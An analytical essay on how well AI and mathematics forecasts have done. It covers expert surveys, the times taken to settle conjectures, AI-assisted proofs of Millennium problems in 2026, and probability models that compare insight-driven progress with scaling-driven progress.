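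Readers also argued about the Python sorting task. It allowed the system only a description of what counts as sorting and some examples, but the AI model Codex had learned from public code that included sorting programs. Rethink Priorities counted the task as done, reasoning that the restriction applied to what the model received during the task, not to its training. One reader thought Whisper transcribed speech better than a typical person in quiet conditions, but not in the noisy conditions with varied accents that the survey had specified. The 2026 results for meetings give this view some support.

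The main difficulty in checking the forecasts was the survey's definition of "feasible". A task counted as feasible when a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, but Rethink Priorities could only count what someone had done publicly. For Angry Birds, the median forecast was four years and the 90% forecast was six, and nobody had beaten the best human players. One reader joked that a researcher at a serious company who solved it might be fired for wasting time. The game may have stayed unsolved because too few people worked on it, as can happen with an unfunded research route, rather than because it was hard.

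### The 2022 survey and later milestones

Alexander graded the same 2016 forecasts and also found no overall bias. Six tasks came earlier than their median dates and six came later. He counted the high-school history essay as achieved in 2023, its median date. But Grace had put the same questions to a mostly different group of researchers in the summer of 2022, and those answers were much worse.

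AI did nine tasks earlier than the new median dates, and the experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had already happened before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents didn't expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Perhaps they assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened. That can't explain the five tasks that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey. The experts had expected those to take four to ten years.

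Every median date was still in the future when Alexander wrote, so no task could have been late yet, and the absence of late tasks isn't evidence of a bias. The size of the early errors is more worrying. Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds about right for how hard a task seems, whatever the current year is. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. If people had been saying "about six years" all along, the 2016 group would look skilful only because the tasks happened to arrive on time. The two groups also had different members. The 2016 result is therefore decent evidence that experts aren't always too optimistic, but it does little to show that they can foresee when a method will arrive.

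Some of the tasks that seemed furthest away to experts surveyed in 2016 were among the first that AI could do. The experts' median forecast for AI proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals was 2066, but AI systems were doing this by December 2026. The survey had also predicted that AI would be able to write short sorting programs by 2026, and by December of that year it was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

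## Open problems in mathematics as a test of forecasts

Mathematical conjectures are a cleaner test of forecasts than chess programs or fusion reactors, because each conjecture is stated on a known date and it is usually clear later whether anyone has proved or disproved it. Mathematicians can use any valid argument to settle a conjecture, so shortcuts should be common in mathematics if they are common in any field.

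### How long conjectures wait

In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland wrote in New Scientist that there was roughly a 50% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem is whether a computer that can quickly check the answer to a puzzle can always find the answer quickly too. They based this estimate on how long it had taken to solve 18 famous problems, and included no unsolved ones. A reader objected that leaving these out could bias the estimate.

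Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied both solved and unsolved conjectures. They found dates for 144 conjectures on a Wikipedia list, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. The simplest model that fitted was an exponential distribution with a hazard rate of 1% a year, which means an average wait of 100 years.

They also tried distributions with heavier tails, but couldn't tell from the data which distribution fit best. Their best lognormal has almost the same median as the exponential but gives a different forecast for very old problems. The last row of the table describes the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, as it stood in 2025.

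| | Exponential fit | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 69 years | 67 years |
| Average wait | 100 years | 137 years |
| Still open after 300 years | 5% | 11% |
| Solved in the next ten years, if already open for 166 | 10% | 6% |

More data of the same kind might not help much. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, so roughly half of all conjectures are less than 35 years old. A conjecture made in 1990 could have been open for at most 22 years by 2012. Even if some conjectures will take many centuries to resolve, few of them have been open long enough for the data to show it.

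The list also leaves out many quick successes. Hisano and Sornette suspected that it was missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to prove, because a conjecture usually becomes famous after people have tried and failed to prove it. A conjecture that someone proves within a year by an unexpected trick may never appear on such a list. The 1% rate is therefore probably too low for conjectures in general, though it may be reasonable for famous ones.

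Their main warning was that the rate at which problems are solved changes over time. There are now more mathematicians, with computers and more earlier results to build on. In the data, the number of solutions grew by about 3.5% a year, faster than the number of new conjectures. They thought this made any firm conclusion impossible, but their best guess was a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024.

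That guess looks too high even on their own model. A constant 1% chance of a solution each year gives 11% over the twelve years from 2012 to 2024. It gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem took its modern form, so the calculation probably included the four decades in which everyone had already failed. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026.

### Forecasts made before the proofs

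In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

That August and September, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of experts, how likely AI was to solve one of the others or substantially help to solve one. The panel included computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy institutes. The median answers of 277 experts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

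Experts who gave low chances often said that the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" and that current AI could only apply known techniques. They also pointed to the record of one solution in 25 years. Those who gave high chances often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need another year or year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes.

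The same record supports very different base rates. One solution in 25 years is 4% a year, which gives a 19% chance of another by the end of 2030. In the FRI interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland counted from when people first posed the problems, which was about a century ago on average. One solution in roughly 700 problem-years gives the remaining six only a 4% chance by 2030. But the Clay Institute chose these problems partly because they had gone unsolved for so long, so counting the years before 2000 makes them look harder than they are. Applying Hisano and Sornette's 1% a year to each of the six gives 27%. All these figures are for a solution by anyone, with or without AI.

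Under the question's rules, a problem counted as solved only when the Clay Institute said so. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and it took seven for the Poincaré conjecture. A solution would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count for 2027, and Mayland gave that only a 2% chance. The experts' median of 10% suggests that many of them missed the rule or were forecasting when a solution would be found, rather than when the institute would recognize it. For 2030 Mayland gave 40%, twice the expert median, mostly because he took Hassabis seriously.

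The forecasting site Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, had several related questions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is the strictest, since the AI must work on its own and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Another user, isinlor (2020), had asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

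| Event | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem independently | January 2025 | 14 | December 2033 |
| The same | August 2025 | 18 | August 2035 |
| The same | June 2026 | 17 | December 2035 |
| Anyone solves the next Millennium problem | November 2025 | 61 | September 2031 |
| Anyone proves or disproves the Riemann hypothesis | November 2025 | 21 | December 2059 |

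The median forecast date for an independent AI solution shifted later by two years while AI was improving quickly, much as the speech researchers' dates had. But there were so few forecasters that one or two people could have caused the change. Forecasters did better at predicting who would find the next solution. In November 2025, the 230 people who had answered isinlor's question gave AI a 38% chance of finding it.

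### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

The first of the year's famous results came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a grid, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat this by a fixed power of n. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics.

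In August an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function (the places where it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out, and Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. The employee told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself.

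Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the best earlier result of 41.6%, but it did not prove the hypothesis. It did so by combining a recent series of papers with one from 2000. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

The Navier–Stokes problem was solved in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can develop a *singularity*, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The company then set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier problems, according to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

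About 100 agents settled one of the easier problems, on the Euler equations for a fluid without friction, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. They found a singularity 88 hours after the effort began. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

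The rumour was wrong. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on these equations with the help of AI models. They had solved a version of the Euler problem but not Navier–Stokes.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they formed 372 groups of related results and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Even if every manuscript solved a different problem, the model would have solved only about 18% of those it tried. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to Free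 Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, Lean's users certified that the statement and the proof were correct. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they checked that the formal statement matched the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, that the code compiled, that it proved that exact statement, and that several independently written checking programs accepted the proof.

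### What was new in the Riemann proof

Mathematicians already had a proof of a similar statement in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's version of that proof limits how many solutions an equation can have by building a function that has a repeated zero at every solution. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a tenfold zero, there can be at most 100 solutions.

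A zero of a function is repeated if the function's derivative is also zero there. Nobody knew how to apply this test to whole numbers, because a number has no slope. Alpöge described what was missing as "something like differentiating whole numbers" in a note that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The new idea was to get the effect of repeated zeros from *theta lifts*, a known technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. Alpöge and Claude chained many of these lifts together, and each had the same effect as one extra repeat. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge had chosen the two ideas to combine and a simple setting to try them in, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the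 finish line".

Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, with a result about Stepanov's method in OpenAI's release, and ends 41 days later. Anthropic may have been right that the techniques from August would not lead to a proof, since the proof started from a different idea. But anyone who concluded that the proof was far away was wrong by decades. Rivest made the same mistake about RSA-129 when he estimated how long one method would take and assumed any method would take that long.

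### How far off the forecasts were

The Navier–Stokes solution came five years before the median Metaculus forecast for the next Millennium problem to be solved, and the Riemann proof came 33 years before its median forecast from a year earlier. On a separate Metaculus question about the Riemann hypothesis, the forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had reached only 2035 a few days before the proof. Users don't always update old predictions, as Mowshowitz points out, so people probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than these forecasts suggest. But *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month before the proof, when Alpöge and Claude were probably already working on the argument.

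Claude was no better at forecasting its own success. In an answer Mowshowitz reproduces, it gave an effort of this kind a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days. That is about half the 0.1% implied by the historical rate of 1% a year, even though few mathematicians in the past had nearly this much help.

It is too early to score the LEAP forecasts. Because the Clay Institute waits two years, the Navier–Stokes solution can't count until at least September 2028, and if the institute takes as long as it did over the Poincaré conjecture, the 2030 question will resolve as "no". Experts who gave 2030 a low chance because the process is slow may be right, but those who gave it a low chance because they thought current AI couldn't solve such a problem were wrong within a year. Hassabis's predicted date was off by only about two months, though a different company found the solution.

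Kokotajlo's advice to widen a forecast in both directions would not have been enough here, at least if the forecaster used a lognormal distribution. In November 2025, a median of December 2059 was 34 years away. A lognormal with that median and σ = 1, the wider of the two spreads used earlier, gives about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a proof within the first year. An exponential with the same median gives a 2% chance. The lognormal nearly rules out a very early success because its hazard rate starts close to zero.

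### An easy route, a new idea or cheap labour

These results were all shortcuts in that they came earlier than forecasters expected, but not all for the same reason. Sometimes the problem had an easy solution that everyone had missed. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, used one ChatGPT prompt to solve an Erdős problem, about 60 years old, on sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* explains that the AI used a formula that was well known in neighbouring areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question.

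Tao said that the people who had tried the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They had all begun with the same standard steps. A shared approach makes failures less informative to a forecaster. Suppose 50 mathematicians try a problem, and each has a 5% chance of finding an easy solution if there is one. If they choose their approaches independently, the chance that they all miss it is 8%, so their failure is good evidence that no easy solution exists. If they all follow the same path, that chance is close to 95%, and a forecaster learns little more from 50 failures than from one.

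Some people have said the same of the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström quotes a suggestion that if AI solved a problem sooner than expected, perhaps the problem was easier than expected. Nate Soares, who writes about the dangers of AI, granted this but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. His reply seems right as far as it goes, because if experts misjudged the difficulty of one problem, they may have misjudged others too.

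However, "easy" doesn't describe this proof well. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (reported in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The chain of theta lifts also seems to have been a new idea rather than a known formula that others had overlooked.

The new idea in the Navier–Stokes solution came largely from humans. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing an unusual approach since 2021 while most others relied on computer simulations. They built a flow from infinitely many layers, each harmless alone, that together produced a singularity. The force pushing the fluid in their version was too rough to satisfy the Clay Institute's rules,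 and the remaining step was to make it smooth. Córdoba said that ten years earlier nobody had believed a singularity existed, so few people would have been looking for one.

Cheap labour mattered as well. If 10,000 agents had all worked the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of work for one person. The true figure is lower because OpenAI started with far fewer agents, and an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's. Still, no mathematics department could have put that much effort into a problem because of a rumour. An OpenAI researcher put the cost at several million dollars.

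Labour also helped to find the ideas. In Anthropic's August experiment, two of the 60 copies of Claude developed the key ideas and 13 others contributed to them, while 30 looked for new ideas and found none. A human team could hardly let half of its members produce nothing.

It is harder to say how much of the Riemann proof came from labour. Alpöge's written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which suggests a lot. But Alpöge expects people to simplify the argument massively soon, so much of that length may be unnecessary, although they may still need the long version to find a short one.

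The mathematician Alessandro Masullo was trying to prove the same hypothesis by a different route. Torres reports that a 940-page draft of his work appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Masullo might have fixed them eventually, but there is no sign that a human was about to prove the hypothesis anyway.

### Why so many results came at once

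If open problems are independent, mathematicians should almost never solve two Millennium problems in the same year. If each of the six remaining problems has a 1% chance of being solved per year, as Hisano and Sornette's fit suggests, the chance of at least two solutions in a given year is 0.15%, or about 1 in 700.

Suppose instead that only a new general method can solve any of the six. Each year there is a 2% chance that such a method appears, and it has a 50% chance of solving any given problem. Each problem still has a 1% chance of being solved per year, but the solutions now tend to come at the same time.

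| | Independent problems | One shared method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people solve a particular problem in a given year | 1% | 1% |
| At least one of the six in a given year | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Two or more in a given year | 0.15% | 1.8% |
| None in 25 years | 22% | 61% |

The shared method makes two solutions in one year about twelve times as likely, but it also makes long periods without a solution more common. A forecaster who saw 25 years without a solution might conclude that each problem was extremely hard, when all of them depended on the same undiscovered method. This weakens the argument from one solution in 25 years, because that record could not show whether the remaining problems would be solved separately or together.

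After the Navier–Stokes result in September, the chance of the Riemann hypothesis being solved in the same year would stay at 1% if the problems were independent, but rise to 50% with the shared method. The real figure for AI was probably in between, since OpenAI's agents had also worked on the Riemann hypothesis in September without solving it.

The results came close together partly because of AI, but also because some problems have similar solutions whatever method people use. Jared Lichtman, who had earlier tried the Erdős problem that Price solved, told Scientific American that such problems had always felt clustered and that the new method supported that impression. One result can also lead to another, as the Euler solution led to the Navier–Stokes one and a result in the October release led to the Riemann proof.

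Rumours can do the same, even when they are false. OpenAI started work on the Millennium problems because it had heard that someone else had succeeded. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compares this to computer security, where the rumour of a flaw can now be enough for others to find it with AI. He asks whether knowing that a solution exists might lead people to spend millions of dollars trying to reach it first.

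Part of the clustering comes from how companies publish. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on one day, but the release date doesn't show when the model found each result. OpenAI also chose which 4,000 problems to try. One model produced all 372 groups, so counting them as 372 separate surprises would greatly exaggerate the evidence in the release.

Forecasters can overreact to a cluster as well. Before the Riemann proof, traders on a prediction market gave P versus NP a 5% chance of being resolved before 2028, and within a week the price had risen above 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the new price an overreaction. Traders on the same market gave a 16% chance that people would verify a solution by the end of 2026, then 37 days away. The new methods may be unable to solve P versus NP. The model failed at most of the problems OpenAI gave it in September and October.

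### Work that is harder to check

A proof is unusually easy to check. Lean can reject a wrong step without human judgement, so an agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep only what works. Mathematicians could also accept the Riemann proof within a day, although nobody yet understood it. Lean can't certify that anyone understands the proof. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting its main ideas will take years.

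AI was noticeably worse at explaining proofs than at finding them, and no program can check an explanation. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof in the project with Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read". Lichtman thought ChatGPT's original proof of the Erdős problem was quite poor too, and an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao then wrote a shorter version that made the main idea clearer.

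Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Häggström also thinks mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research, and he names software engineering and cybersecurity as the other fields in which AI advanced enormously over the past year. Those two fields often have quick tests as well, since people can run a program or try an attack.

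But a clear test can still take a lot of time and money. Checking a step in a proof takes almost no time, but to find out whether a new way of training AI models works, someone has to train a model with it. An agent can therefore make far fewer failed attempts in this kind of research, which may put it closer to household robots than to Go. A forecaster who expects the surprises of 2026 to repeat in another field should ask how much time and money it takes there to find out that an idea is wrong.

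## Why scaling could give narrower arrival times than insight

The Riemann proof came 33 years before its median forecast, partly because it used an idea nobody had foreseen. If a goal depends instead on something that grows steadily, such as computing power, it seems natural to expect smaller surprises. Simple probability models show how much smaller they could be, and how much a forecaster has to know to get that improvement.

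### One missing insight

Suppose a goal needs a single insight, and the chance that somebody finds it is the same every year until they do. Call this hazard rate r, so that r = 0.03 means roughly a 3% chance per year. The chance that the arrival time T is longer than t years is

P(T > t) = e^(−rt)

The arrival time follows an exponential distribution with a median of 0.693/r, so a median of 20 years means r is about 0.035 per year. At that rate, one in ten such insights arrives within 3 years, and one in ten takes more than 66. The range is wide even though the forecaster knows r exactly, because the timing is random.

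In practice nobody knows r. Suppose half the problems in a field are easy, with a hazard rate of 10% a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 1%. The average rate starts at 5.5%. After 20 years people have solved 86% of the easy problems but only 18% of the hard ones, so the average rate for the remaining problems is 2.3%. The average falls because the unsolved problems are now mostly hard ones, not because any problem has become harder. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) notes that the hazard rate of such a mixture always falls over time.

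A forecaster can allow for any positive value of r by giving it a *gamma distribution*, a flexible curve with a shape parameter a and an inverse scale parameter b, which is measured in years. The average value of r is then a/b, and a larger a means that the forecaster is surer of it. To find the chance of waiting more than t years, average e^(−rt) over all the possible rates, weighting each by how likely it is:

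P(T > t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) × [b^a r^(a−1) e^(−br) / Γ(a)] dr = (b / (b + t))^a

The part in square brackets is the gamma distribution, and Γ(a) is a constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1. After t years without success, the hazard rate is a/(b + t), so it keeps falling.

With a = 1 and b = 20, the median is still 20 years, but the 90th percentile rises from 66 years to 180. One insight in a hundred takes more than 1,980 years, compared with 133 when r is known. The tail is so heavy that the average wait is infinite when a is 1 or less. A forecaster who is more certain about r gets a narrower range; with a = 4 and the same median, the 90th percentile is 82 years.

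Not knowing how hard a problem is makes a very long delay much more likely, but an early success only slightly more likely. One insight in ten now arrives within 2.2 years instead of 3.0.

### A quantity that grows to a threshold

For scaling-driven progress, suppose researchers reach the goal once some quantity, such as the computing power used to train an AI system, has doubled d times. This quantity grows by an average of v doublings a year, called the *drift*. Growth also varies randomly, and the size of this noise is s, measured in doublings per square root of a year. After t years, the total growth has a standard deviation of s√t doublings.

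The arrival time is the first moment when total growth reaches d. It follows an *inverse Gaussian distribution*, with

mean = d / v

standard deviation = √(d s² / v³)

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((vt − d) / (s√t)) + e^(2vd/s²) × Φ(−(vt + d) / (s√t))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term in the last formula is the chance that the quantity is above the threshold at time t, and the second is the chance that it crossed earlier but has since fallen back below.

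If a goal is ten doublings away and progress averages half a doubling a year, with a yearly standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the mean arrival time is 20 years and its standard deviation is about 4.5 years. The spread is small because good and bad years partly cancel. After 20 years the noise typically amounts to 2.2 doublings, which take about 4.5 years at the average rate.

| Model | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance within 10 years |
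|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insight, known hazard rate | 3.0 years | 20 years | 66 years | 29% |
| One insight, unknown hazard rate (a = 1, b = 20) | 2.2 years | 20 years | 180 years | 33% |
| Scaling, everything known | 14.7 years | 19.5 years | 26 years | 0.1% |

The scaling model gives a range of arrival times that is narrower on both sides, so it nearly rules out both shortcuts and long delays. If the goal is still out of reach after 26 years, the hazard rate is about 31% a year and rising, because the quantity being scaled is probably close to the threshold. With an insight of unknown difficulty, the expected remaining wait instead grows as time passes without success.

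### When the trend is less certain

Nobody knows exactly how much computing power a new ability will need. If it is equally likely to need 5, 10 or 15 doublings, the standard deviation of its arrival time rises from 4.5 years to 9.3.

The expected time to reach a goal is its distance, d, divided by the growth rate, v, so a slower rate adds more time than an equally faster one saves. For a goal 10 doublings away, growth of a quarter of a doubling a year instead of a half adds 20 years, while growth of three quarters saves less than 7. Equal uncertainty in both directions about the rate therefore increases the expected delay on average.

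If the rate might be close to zero, the tail becomes heavy. Suppose every rate from zero to one doubling a year is equally likely. If we ignore the noise, the chance of waiting more than t years is 10/t for any t above 10. The median is still 20 years, but the 90th percentile is 100 and the average is infinite. Very long delays are about as hard to rule out as they are for an insight of unknown difficulty.

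Growth can also stop, leaving no drift. Random variation still eventually carries the quantity over the threshold, but if the threshold is ten doublings away, the median wait is 879 years and the mean is infinite. The chance that the quantity hasn't yet crossed falls only as the inverse square root of time, so halving that chance takes four times as long.

| Assumption | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
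|---|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 15 years | 20 years | 26 years |
| Threshold of 5, 10 or 15 doublings | 8 years | 20 years | 33 years |
| Growth of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 doublings a year | 12 years | 20 years | 45 years |
| Growth anywhere from 0 to 1 doubling a year, no noise | 11 years | 20 years | 100 years |
| 20% chance that growth stops for good halfway | 15 years | 21 years | about 230 years |

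A one-in-five chance that the trend stops halfway barely changes the median arrival time, but it makes the 90th percentile later than it would be for an insight of unknown difficulty. The thin tail for scaling therefore depends on the trend lasting and on the forecaster knowing where the threshold is.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo and two colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold model of this kind to predict when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

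Other values they discuss give quite different waits. With the 3.5-month doubling time suggested by surveys of Anthropic's employees, the wait is 15 months. If AI speeds engineers up by only 4% today, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, the wait is 44 months. So even the starting point is uncertain, and it matters more here than the threshold, since using a threshold of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months.

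The three forecasters also disagreed about unknown unknowns. Eli Lifland moved the dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same with an earlier model, moving its median from December 2028 to 2030 for a slightly harder milestone, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Brendan, the third forecaster, also thought unknown unknowns should push the median later, and lowered the estimated chance of success by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo stayed close to the model's output, moving it one month earlier.

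Lifland's caution seems reasonable, since a model's errors can be larger than the random variation it includes. The same group, AI Futures Project, reported in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that improvements to its modelling had moved its median forecast for fully automated coding by roughly 3 to 5 years. An earlier forecast by Cotra relied on the only available study of how fast AI algorithms were improving, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* describes that study's estimate as far too low.

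### Many small insights

The time to reach a goal that depends on insights can also be predictable if the goal needs enough of them. Suppose it needs n insights, one after another, each with the same known hazard rate, and the whole series takes 20 years on average. The standard deviation of the total time is 20/√n years, which falls as n grows because short and long waits partly cancel. It is 20 years for one insight, 10 for four, and about 4.5 for twenty.

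The total time for twenty insights that take a year each on average therefore has the same mean and standard deviation as in the scaling model. Insight and scaling differ only in degree, which is how the inventions behind Moore's law could add up to a smooth trend.

This works only if the forecaster knows the pace. Suppose instead that all twenty insights share one unknown hazard rate, with a = 1, and the median is again 20 years. The 90th percentile is then about 134 years, not much less than the 180 years for a single insight. Averaging over many steps reduces the effect of luck, but not the effect of an error that all the steps share. It also doesn't help if the forecaster doesn't know how many insights the goal requires.

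### The Median Group's count of insights

In 2018 the Median Group published a forecast in which that number is the main unknown. The group listed major technical insights in the history of AI and assumed that AI advances as such insights accumulate. It set aside improvements that come only from more computing power.

According to Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts, the Median Group built the model by counting discoveries it judged at least as important as the LSTM, a type of neural network that handles sequences, and fitting a straight line to their number since 1945. The user then estimates what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. A user who says half will expect the rest to take about as long again. Instead of a single share, the user can choose a *Pareto distribution*, under which the chance of needing more than k times as many insights as researchers have found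 so far is (1/k)^a.

If insights have arrived at a steady rate for E years, needing k times as many means that the whole effort takes k times as long. The chance of waiting more than t further years is therefore

P(T > t) = (E / (E + t))^a

This is the formula for an insight with an unknown hazard rate, with E in place of b. But here the insights arrive steadily, and the heavy tail comes entirely from not knowing how many are needed. In that respect, this is a scaling model with an unknown threshold.

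Epoch AI reports that the model gives an 8% chance of transformative or general AI by 2050, a 15% chance by 2100 and a median after the year 3000. Setting E to 77 years (1945 to 2022) and a to 0.23 gives roughly the same figures, with 7% by 2050, 15% by 2100 and a median around the year 3500. Someone who chooses such a small value for a thinks researchers may well need many times more insights than they have found.

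The results depend heavily on this choice, and Epoch AI also questions the straight line. Researchers may have already found the easiest insights, which would make the forecast too early, or growing investment may speed up their progress, which would make it too late. Counting insights also ignores the possibility that a general method will make several of them unnecessary, as happened in speech recognition. When Epoch AI's staff combined five models, they gave this one 3% of the weight, compared with 50% for Cotra's forecast based on computing power.

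### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked what someone should believe about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research and that it had not yet produced AGI. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Davidson did not try to count insights.

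Davidson began with *Laplace's rule of succession*. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at the outset that every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After N failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(N + 2). Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI research is usually taken to have begun, there had been 64 failures by 2020. The chance of 16 more is

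65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

This leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The formula (b/(b + t))^a gives the matching 80% chance of no AGI by then, with a = 1, b = 65 and t = 16.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out a problem with the rule, which would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, estimated from similar cases such as other ambitious technologies and mathematical conjectures. A second number, the *virtual successes*, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

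Both fit the same formula. Here a is the number of virtual successes, and b is roughly the number of failed trials plus a divided by the first-trial probability. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, b was about 364 in 2020. This gives a 4% chance by 2036 and a median wait of another 364 years. The 64 failed trials had lowered the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it is far away.

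Instead of a year, Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. A doubling of computing power is then about 70 trials, so trials happen quickly when computing power grows fast. The central estimates for 2036 were 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. Success in these versions still depends on luck, but trials come with growth instead of time, so they stop if growth stops.

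Davidson combined the three definitions, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other plausible inputs gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

Most of that range comes from the first-trial probability, which is also the hardest input to justify. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that AI research had no clear first trial, and that the first trial's chance of success can't be used to estimate the chances of later ones. The second objection is too strong if the trials share an unknown chance of success, because an estimate of that chance then applies to all of them. But the estimate depends on which cases we judge similar, and the mathematics can't make that judgement more reliable.

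The model also gives every trial the same chance of success, as if earlier work didn't bring the goal closer. Davidson tried versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These made success less likely in the first decades but gave similar figures for 2036, because the model doesn't specify how many are already complete. Davidson left such evidence out on purpose, so someone who can see what current AI systems do should adjust the result, and by 2026 that adjustment would be large.

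### Lindy's law and the next paradigm

*Lindy's law* is the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. One argument for it is that if you come across a process at a random moment in its life, the share of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If the process has lasted E years, the chance that it lasts more than t further years is then E/(E + t), which is the earlier formula with a = 1 and b = E.

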